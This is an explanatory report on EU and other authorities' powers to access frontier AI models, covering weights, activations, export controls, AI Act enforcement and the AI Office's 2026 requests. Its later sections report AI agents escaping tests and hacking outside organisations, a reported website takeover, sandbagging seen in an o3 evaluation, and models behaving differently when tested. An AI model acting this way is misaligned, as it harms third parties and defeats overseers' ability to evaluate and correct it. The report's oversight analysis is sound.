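# Foreign Regulators' Access to Frontier AI Models and National Security Conflicts

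## What does access to a frontier model mean, and which foreign authorities want it?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them, and people use them almost everywhere, so authorities in other countries often want to examine models whose developers they have little power over. A regulator may want to check a company's safety claims. A cybersecurity agency may want to use a model to find weaknesses in its country's software before an attacker with the same model does. The developer's home government may regard the model as a security asset to keep from rivals and perhaps from allies. A foreign authority that asks for access can then face export controls, informal pressure from the home government, or the company's wish to protect its secrets.

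The seriousness of the conflict depends a good deal on the access the authority asks for, which can range from typing questions into a website to taking a copy of the model.

### The levels of access

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Most leading developers therefore keep them on their own computers and sell API access, which lets customers send inputs over a network and receive outputs. Deep access means any access beyond that public service. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access in terms borrowed from software testing. A reviewer with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, one with grey-box access sees some of the internals, and one with white-box access sees all of them. The paper adds "outside-the-box"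 access, which covers material about how the company made the model, such as code, data and documents.

The public API is the shallowest level of access. A reviewer can put thousands of questions to the model and record the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for an informative audit, since the answers are concrete evidence about the system that people use. But no finite set of queries covers every possible input, so this testing can prove that a failure exists but almost never that none does. Safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. When a model gives no answer to a question about culturing a pathogen, the reviewer cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the reply. A leak at this level would do the developer almost no harm, because any paying customer sees the same outputs.

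Developers can remove the ambiguity by giving reviewers access to a version without safeguards, which evaluators call a "helpful-only" model. The developer leaves out the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can also switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The reviewer then learns roughly what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its protections. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack, even though the weights stay where they are. So could anyone who stole the evaluator's login. The paper classes this as black-box access because the reviewer still sees only outputs, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as outside-the-box access. Because the terms are not settled,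 two officials who both ask for "black-box access" may want different things.

The next kind of access is to a model's internal states, which include the intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computes between question and answer, and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters its users' politics. With the API alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but access to activations lets the auditor train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no such information to act on, which is much stronger evidence than a set of transcripts that show no flattery.

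The risk at this level of access is that outsiders could reconstruct the model. They can work out its size and architecture from its word probabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues, and full access to activations and gradients (the signals that steer training) might let a reviewer recover parts of the weights. Casper and colleagues judge that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that sharing certain products of weights and activations could make reconstruction possible.

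Access to source code, the human-readable programs that train and run the model, seems to give reviewers the least benefit for the risk to the developer. Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, but their own case for code access is fairly modest. They say it spares auditors from working out settings that took the developer weeks or months to find. The loss from a leak could be large. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, treats code as one of several places where a company's techniques can be found. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every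 eight months. A thief could apply stolen techniques to every later model, but would gain much less without chips, data and good engineers.

A copy of the weights, by contrast, is useful at once. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), found that a thief would also need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which the study priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Whoever held the copy could remove the safeguards, and nobody could monitor its use or recall it.

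It is less obvious what a reviewer gains from holding the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever tests they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model. In their comparison, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy. The interfaces for de facto access need to be both flexible and secure, and in 2024 researchers were still working out how to build them. A regulator with its own copy would gain independence, since the developer could neither watch the tests nor cut them off.

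Training data and internal documents can show what the company did and what it knew. Auditors of widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed, and querying a model would not have traced it to its source. Reports of a company's own tests can show whether it published only the results it obtained with safeguards switched on. But a competitor could also learn from these documents how the company selects its data, and test transcripts may contain details about specific pathogens or working methods for getting past the filters. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another. This concern applies with some force to a regulator that supervises all of them.

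The length of access matters as well as its depth. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as adequate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside access is often limited to the API and remains at the developer's discretion.

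### Why the developers' location matters

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the most powerful models come from American companies. Those companies keep their weights private, so a European authority that wants more than public API access needs the cooperation of a firm under US jurisdiction. Europe has no comparable developer with which it could practise or set a precedent.

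China's position is different because its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and the strongest models that anyone can download are now Chinese. A foreign authority with enough computing power can download one, read its activations, retrain it and remove its safeguards without permission. These levels of access are the hardest to obtain from an American company. But the training code, the data and the internal test reports generally stay in China, so an inspector may find it no easier to learn how a Chinese company built its model.

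Chinese models also compete with American ones. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes Chinese models as an alternative that American export controls cannot reach. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each restriction on American models gives other governments some reason to use Chinese models too.

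### Four kinds of authority

The authorities that ask for access differ in legal position, and it helps to keep them apart even where they want the same model.

The AI Office is the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the legal power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. These powers apply to a model's "provider", the Act's term for the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company has its headquarters.

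The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them to give it access. In spring 2026, it was the only European authority that had tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. RUSI plausibly suggests that companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI cannot fine them over what they show it. The weakness of voluntary access is that a company can end it, or shorten it to a few days, whenever it likes.

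ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wants models for cyber defence, as do the national cyber agencies. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. A model that finds software flaws quickly lets defenders repair them before attackers can exploit them. ENISA therefore probably needs a capable model with few restrictions on security work, and has little use for training data or source code. It too can get access only by agreement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. ENISA's access does not mean that the EU's AI regulator inspected the model.

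The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls entry to the Chinese market by assessing generative AI services before their public release. Only developers that want to launch in China have to show the CAC anything, and they must decide how much to reveal to a state that the US government treats as its chief technological rival.

### The vocabulary of export control

Export controls are the main legal tool a home state can use to restrict such access. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these rules, an "item" is a physical good, software, or technology (the information needed to develop, produce or use something). Most items can be exported without a "licence", which is the government's permission for a particular export. Whether one is required depends on the item, its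 destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an "export" to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in whatever manner, so sending a file to Brussels counts. Under the same rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the compiled form that machines run. BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance explains that the rule also does not apply to people who have become citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

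The threshold for a "release" is low. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, one occurs when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when somebody explains the technology aloud. Boston College's compliance glossary, *Key Definitions*, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ordinary ways this happens.

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors who need full access work in a secure room at the developer's premises, so that no copy leaves the building. This guards against theft, but export law still applies to the visit. If a German official from the AI Office reads training code on a screen in San Francisco, the company has made a deemed export to Germany. Whether it needed a licence depends on whether the United States controls that code for that destination. Export law can also apply when someone abroad passes controlled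 technology to a national of a third country. BIS calls this a "deemed re-export", and it could matter to the AI Office, which recruits from 27 member states.

### Three reasons why access may not come

Regulators in Brussels may lack access to a model for different reasons, which vary in who made the decision and what could change it. These cases look the same to the regulators, and public debate tends to describe all of them as refusals.

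Sometimes a developer's home government forbids foreign access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' use of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company under such an order would break its own country's law by giving a foreign inspector access, even if it wanted to, and only the government that issued the order can lift it or grant an exception. The US government did not publish the directive, so outsiders may not be able to check its terms.

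A home state may instead ask the company to wait. A White House executive order of early June 2026 comes close to this. It provides for a preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. RUSI mentions no ban on showing a model to a foreign regulator afterwards. The preview is voluntary, but RUSI doubts how free that choice is for a firm that hopes for government contracts or has just been in a dispute with the Pentagon.

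The company itself may also decline to give access, or not offer it. It may fear for its trade secrets, lack staff to supervise the visit, or prefer not to hand evidence to a body that can fine it. A regulator's legal powers are most useful in this case, because no other government stands in the way. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding access. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings with the Commission. Many took that as Anthropic keeping Europe out, but when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman would not say.

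## What can the EU AI Office demand from a developer outside Europe?

Once a developer has put a model on the EU market, the AI Office can demand access to nearly everything the company's own engineers can see, including the weights and source code. It has the same powers over a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou as over one in Paris. The Office must explain why it needs the access, and it has a much weaker claim to a model that the developer keeps out of Europe.

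### How the AI Act reaches companies abroad

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company does this when, for example, it opens an API to European customers, uploads the weights to a public repository, builds the model into a chatbot or phone app, or installs a copy on a customer's computers. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

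A developer can also become a provider without selling anything in Europe. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The Commission regards the American company as the provider, unless that company has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Canadian firm becomes the provider instead. The AI Office would then have legal power over a firm that may have only API access to the model and so be unable to hand over the weights.

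Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before they release a model. Article 54 allows the AI Office to address the representative in addition to the company or instead of it, so the Office always has someone in the EU to send demands to. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the representative may be only a contact point, unable to access the developer's servers.

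The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will cross it. Because companies reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, and accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%.

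A provider may argue that its model should be excluded from the category because it is less advanced than the leading models. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason for exclusion. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what follows. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and most must keep technical documentation on how they built and tested the model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it (including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Companies that publish their weights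 under an open licence need not keep the documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The AI Office usually starts with the records that all these duties generate.

### Requests for documents and for the model

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National authorities that want information from a provider can ask the Office to request it for them. The Office can also act on a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. Before making a formal request, the Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards.

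Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. "Additional information" is a broad term that could well include internal test reports, records of how the company selected its training data, or a list of the employees who can copy the weights.

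Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the Commission's guidelines. They have to show by their own means that they comply with the AI Act, whereas for signatories the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code, while Meta declined.

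Documents are limited as evidence because a company can honestly describe tests that were poor. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, although the article does not require the Board's consent. It must also have one of two grounds for evaluating a model. The first is to check compliance when the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so in a compliance case it has to ask for documents first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The second ground does not require the Office to ask for documents first, so in an emergency it could go straight to the model.

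The Commission must state in its access request the reasons, the deadline, and the fine for refusing. Article 92 lets it request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, so a developer could have disputed at length whether they counted as an appropriate technical means.

### What "access" includes

The European Commission tried to rule out that argument with its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July and which took effect on 10 August. The regulation sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. Under its Article 2, each demand for access takes the form of a Commission decision, which must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit.

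The article then lists what such a decision may cover, starting with API access, "internal access" (a term the regulation does not define), source code and model weights. Inspectors with the weights could retrain the model to find out what it can do with its safeguards removed. The Commission may also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, where inspectors could check which filters are running and how well the company protects the weights from theft. Finally, it may ask to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. This presumably includes reading the model's activations and changing them to see how the output changes. For example, an inspector might suppress the activations that indicate the model is being tested, then see whether it behaves worse.

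Access may also include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees of the ...". If some of the company's researchers use a version without safeguards, the Commission can ask for the same access. If the regulation had stopped at employee access, a developer that lets no employee copy the weights could have objected that the Commission was asking for more than any engineer had.

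The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means sending a copy to Brussels or letting the Commission work with the model on the developer's machines, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The Commission would have to specify in its decision which one it wanted. A developer would probably resist providing a copy much more strongly.

Several provisions deal with the quality of access. The decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (how many queries the system can handle in a given time). An evaluation can take many thousands of queries, so a slow account could spoil it even if the provider never openly refused access. Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. An automatic filter that suspended the inspectors'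 account for asking about nerve agents would presumably be such a constraint. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that record the inspectors' work.

Training data is not on the list, so the Commission would have to request it as information under Article 91 or argue that an employee's level of access includes it.

### How the text changed after the March draft

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. According to a detailed description by PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the draft already included weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected on the day of publication that the employee clause would set a different standard for each provider, and proposed limiting access to what was "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". It also complained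 that providers could not contest the terms before having to comply. Among larger industry groups, BSA (2026), which represents software companies, listed the scope of the access powers first among its objections, and CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called for "significant improvements".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, defended access to weights in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), citing a case from 2025. The independent evaluator METR had tested OpenAI's o3 model and reported that its own set-up was not robust to "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. According to Uuk, nobody could have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning. The example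 is a good argument against relying on the API alone, but a weaker one for access to weights, because a developer can show an evaluator the reasoning without handing over anything else.

The final text gave the industry groups less than they wanted. It kept the employee clause, and the decision must now also specify tools and a time limit. It does require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is closer to the wording AI & Partners proposed. Providers also now have at least 21 days, up from 14, to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in a fine case. They still have no separate procedure for contesting the terms of access in advance, although they can ask for more time if they give their reasons before the deadline.

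Uuk also asked the Commission to state that its powers cover the model both with and without safeguards. The final text does not mention versions without safeguards. The Commission can probably still get them through the employee clause, at least where the company's staff use such a version, but an explicit rule would have been easier to enforce. The Commission also did not adopt either of Uuk's recommendations to match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, and to require the Commission to publish summaries of its findings.

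### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. The person who reads the activations of a foreign developer's model may therefore be an academic or an employee of a testing company, and may later work for a competitor.

Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk found the draft weaker than the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But he also proposed waiving restrictions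 on past ties until August 2028, because few people can do this work and many of them are now in the AI industry.

The final regulation requires experts to submit a declaration of interest, which the draft did not, according to Uuk. It lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt or who fails to protect business secrets. Uuk had also recommended banning experts from joining an AI provider for 12 months afterwards, but the regulation does not include this. The developer can submit reasoned objections about an expert but has no veto. Its objections can lead to a dismissal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria.

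### Corrective measures, interim measures and fines

If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission may request under Article 93 that the provider comply with its documentation, copyright and representation duties. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

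The condition on risk-reduction measures gives a developer some reason to resist an evaluation, because the Commission cannot easily meet it if inspectors never get access to the model. The Commission could still ask the provider to withdraw the model, since the article does not require a completed evaluation first, but it would have to defend such a drastic step as "necessary and appropriate" with little evidence about the model itself.

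Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. A refusal to give access might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show urgency, and a refusal alone provides little evidence of the danger.

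The power to impose interim measures may be vulnerable to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention such measures, and the Act authorised the Commission to write rules on "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards". A company that suddenly lost access to the European market would surely argue that a ban falls under neither. Uuk called it arbitrary that the power exists only before proceedings open and asked the Commission to remove this limit, but the Commission kept it.

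Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's substantive rules, failed to answer a document request properly, ignored a requested measure, or failed to give access for an evaluation. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for refusing access without proving that the model is dangerous or that the provider neglected any safety duty.

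The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the provider's conduct continues, the period starts when the conduct ends. Each formal step in the investigation, including a request for access, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### An example from first request to fine

A hypothetical American developer has a worldwide turnover of EUR 20 billion in 2026. It trained its latest model with 4 × 10^25 operations, notified the Commission, appointed a representative in Dublin and opened its API to European customers in October 2026.

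On 11 January 2027 the Commission uses Article 91 to request all the company's test results on cyberattacks within four weeks. The company sends results for the public version with its safeguards on. It withholds results from tests without safeguards, saying that they describe working attacks. The AI Office concludes that the information is insufficient, holds a structured dialogue that does not resolve the dispute, and consults the Board.

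In March the Commission adopts an access decision that gives the company 30 days to provide an API for a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to read and change activations, and access to the weights on the company's own servers. The company provides the API but refuses the rest. The Commission opens proceedings in May and in June sends its preliminary findings that the company failed to give the required access and that its January answer was incomplete. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may read the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts named by the company may normally see the full file.

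The Commission adopts its decision in October 2027. It can fine the company up to 3% of its EUR 20 billion turnover, which is EUR 600 million, or about eleven days of revenue. The fine would probably be lower, because the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the offence and the company provided part of the access. The Commission must also take account of any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. If the turnover had been EUR 400 million, the maximum would have been the fixed sum of EUR 15 million, because 3% would have been only EUR 12 million.

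The law fixes only one of these intervals, the 21 days. The Commission sets the other deadlines case by case, and a real investigation could easily take longer.

A company that has paid a fine might still refuse to give the AI Office access to its model. Both the Act and the Implementing Regulation mention "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws accumulate for as long as a company disobeys. But neither text provides grounds, a procedure or a maximum for them. Uuk pointed this out about the draft regulation, and the Commission did not add these provisions to the final version. The Commission's remaining options would be to fine the company again, if the courts allowed a second fine for the same refusal, or to request that it withdraw the model.

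### Appropriateness and the courts

The company in the example could have gone to court in March, when it received the access decision. Its best argument would probably have been that the access was not appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The strength of that argument depends on what the AI Office wants to find out. If it wants to know whether the model can help a beginner write malicious code, an API without safeguards may well be enough, and a demand for the training code would be hard to defend. If it suspects that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, outputs alone could mislead the inspectors, and access to internal states is much easier to justify. Copies of the weights would be the hardest to justify, because the Commission would have to explain why it could not answer the same question by working on the developer's servers.

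A provider could also challenge the Implementing Regulation itself. The Commission cannot use such a regulation to give itself powers that the Act does not grant, and the Act refers to source code but not to weights. The Commission can reply that the Act mentions source code as one example of "appropriate technical means" and that weights are another. This seems the stronger position, because testing a model means running it, which requires its weights.

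The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. It can annul an unlawful access decision but cannot replace it with one of its own. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, although the court can order a suspension in urgent cases. Without one, the company has to either comply while it sues or risk a fine. If it complies, a judgment two years later cannot undo what inspectors have already learned, so the request for suspension may matter more to a developer than the final ruling.

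A recital to the Act, reproduced in the legal database Springlex, also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections where the Act itself provides too few. These include the right to be told the reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to be heard before it is taken.

### Models that are not on the EU market

The powers described so far apply only where there is a provider, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. A developer that offers a model only to selected partners in the United States has not done so. If it also forbids those partners to use the model in products for Europe, the AI Office appears to have no right to documents, access or anything else concerning that model. Selling other models in the EU would not change this, because the Act's duties apply to each model separately.

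Supplying a model to even one European partner could bring its developer under the AI Act. A model can be placed on the EU market without a public launch, and the Commission's guidelines list installing a copy on a customer's own infrastructure as an example. A developer that supplies a restricted model to a single Spanish bank under a commercial contract has probably placed it on the market. It is less clear whether supplying it to a public agency for defensive testing counts, because the agency may not be a customer and the supply may not be a commercial activity. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 raises this question. If sharing a model with a European cyber agency also gave the AI Office authority over the developer, developers would have a reason not to share it.

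It is uncertain whether the AI Office could compel access to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission expects developers to notify it before training ends, and it considers that a model's life, along with the duty to manage its risks, begins with the main training run. These positions are compatible if the developer plans to release the model in Europe, since it then has to prepare for upcoming duties. The provision on interim measures suggests that the Commission thinks it can act before release, because those measures include preventing a model from reaching the market.

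Even if a company keeps a model for its own use, the Commission considers the model placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would include a model that screens every message on a European chatbot, but not one that researchers use only for experiments. A model that writes most of the code for the company's commercial products is a less clear case. That use might count as "essential", but the Commission's guidelines give no such example, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

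The AI Office's strongest basis for demanding access to a restricted model may be the Commission's broad definition of a single model. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large training run counts as the same model throughout its life. Suppose a developer uses one base model to make a cautious version for the general public and a version with strong hacking abilities for a few American partners. If the cautious version is on sale in Europe, the Commission could say that the model is on the market and demand access to both versions. The developer would reply that it never offered the hacking version to anyone in the EU, and that the Commission adopted its broad definition so that companies would keep one set of documents up to date. No court has decided this question. A developer could avoid such a demand by training the restricted model from scratch,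 but that would require a second large training run.

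## How has the AI Office used its powers, and why would a foreign developer comply?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent companies written questions and, as far as the public record shows, took no stronger action. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any access decision under Article 92, formal proceedings against a model provider, or fines. No developer has yet had to choose between giving European inspectors access to its model and being fined for refusing, so any explanation of why one would comply is partly a prediction.

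### The first requests for information

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel them to answer, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had disclosed in July that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations.

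The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. He describes the Office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative". Every request was titled "Simple request for information", but providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

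Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI could steal a model. It also asked how they monitor use after release, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how much access they give external evaluators. A company that has told the Office it lets a private testing firm read its model's activations will find it harder to argue later that the same access is inappropriate for the Office.

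It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, quotes a spokesman as saying that the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia covered safety and security as well as training. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, so a company may have been left out because it had been helpful.

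### Questions about the incidents

In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about another incident, in which OpenAI agents reportedly took over a German website (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to particular incidents before. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its authority over them depends largely on their availability there.

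In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's hacks. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions may have been part of the October requests or a further round.

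The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Martino Lena cites one such report from OpenAI, which wrote in its published safety document for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. OpenAI can explain that decision in writing, but a written answer can hardly show whether the model has that disposition. If the Office doubts the explanation, it has a fairly good argument for access to the model's internal states.

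On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This is good evidence that neither company had received an access decision by then. The evidence for other providers is weaker, because no decision has been announced but the Commission could keep one confidential.

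Gaps in the companies' answers to the formal requests could give the Office grounds for a compliance evaluation. It did not have those grounds when the gaps were in information the companies had volunteered in the summer.

The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so the companies may have a defence that would end the matter earlier. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a model that Europeans could already buy, such as Sol, then OpenAI's flagship and one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. A company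 can hardly treat a product as research whenever its own staff run it. The Commission's authority over an unreleased model is much less certain.

### Who would carry out an evaluation

News reports in July put the Office's staff at 36, 38 or 145, depending on whom they counted. A Commission official gave the fullest breakdown to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36 as the size of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, presumably the same safety team counted slightly differently. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s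 AI Office*).

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, presented them as a new team, but according to Soares they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with all 38, the Office would be well short of the staffing recommended by Pour Demain, a policy group that favours strict enforcement. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the group recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had complained to the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

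A small staff can send a questionnaire to 30 companies, but testing a model takes far more labour. It requires specialists in dangerous subjects such as virology or network intrusion, engineers who can draw out a model's full ability, software to run thousands of tests, and lawyers who can defend the access decision if the developer sues. Suppose the Office assigned two specialists to each of four risks (biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation), added four engineers, and gave them 20 working days with the model and another 20 to prepare and write up. One evaluation would then occupy 12 people for about two months, nearly a third of a safety team of 38. The true figures could be quite different, but the team probably could not examine every leading model this way, because developers release a new generation every few months.

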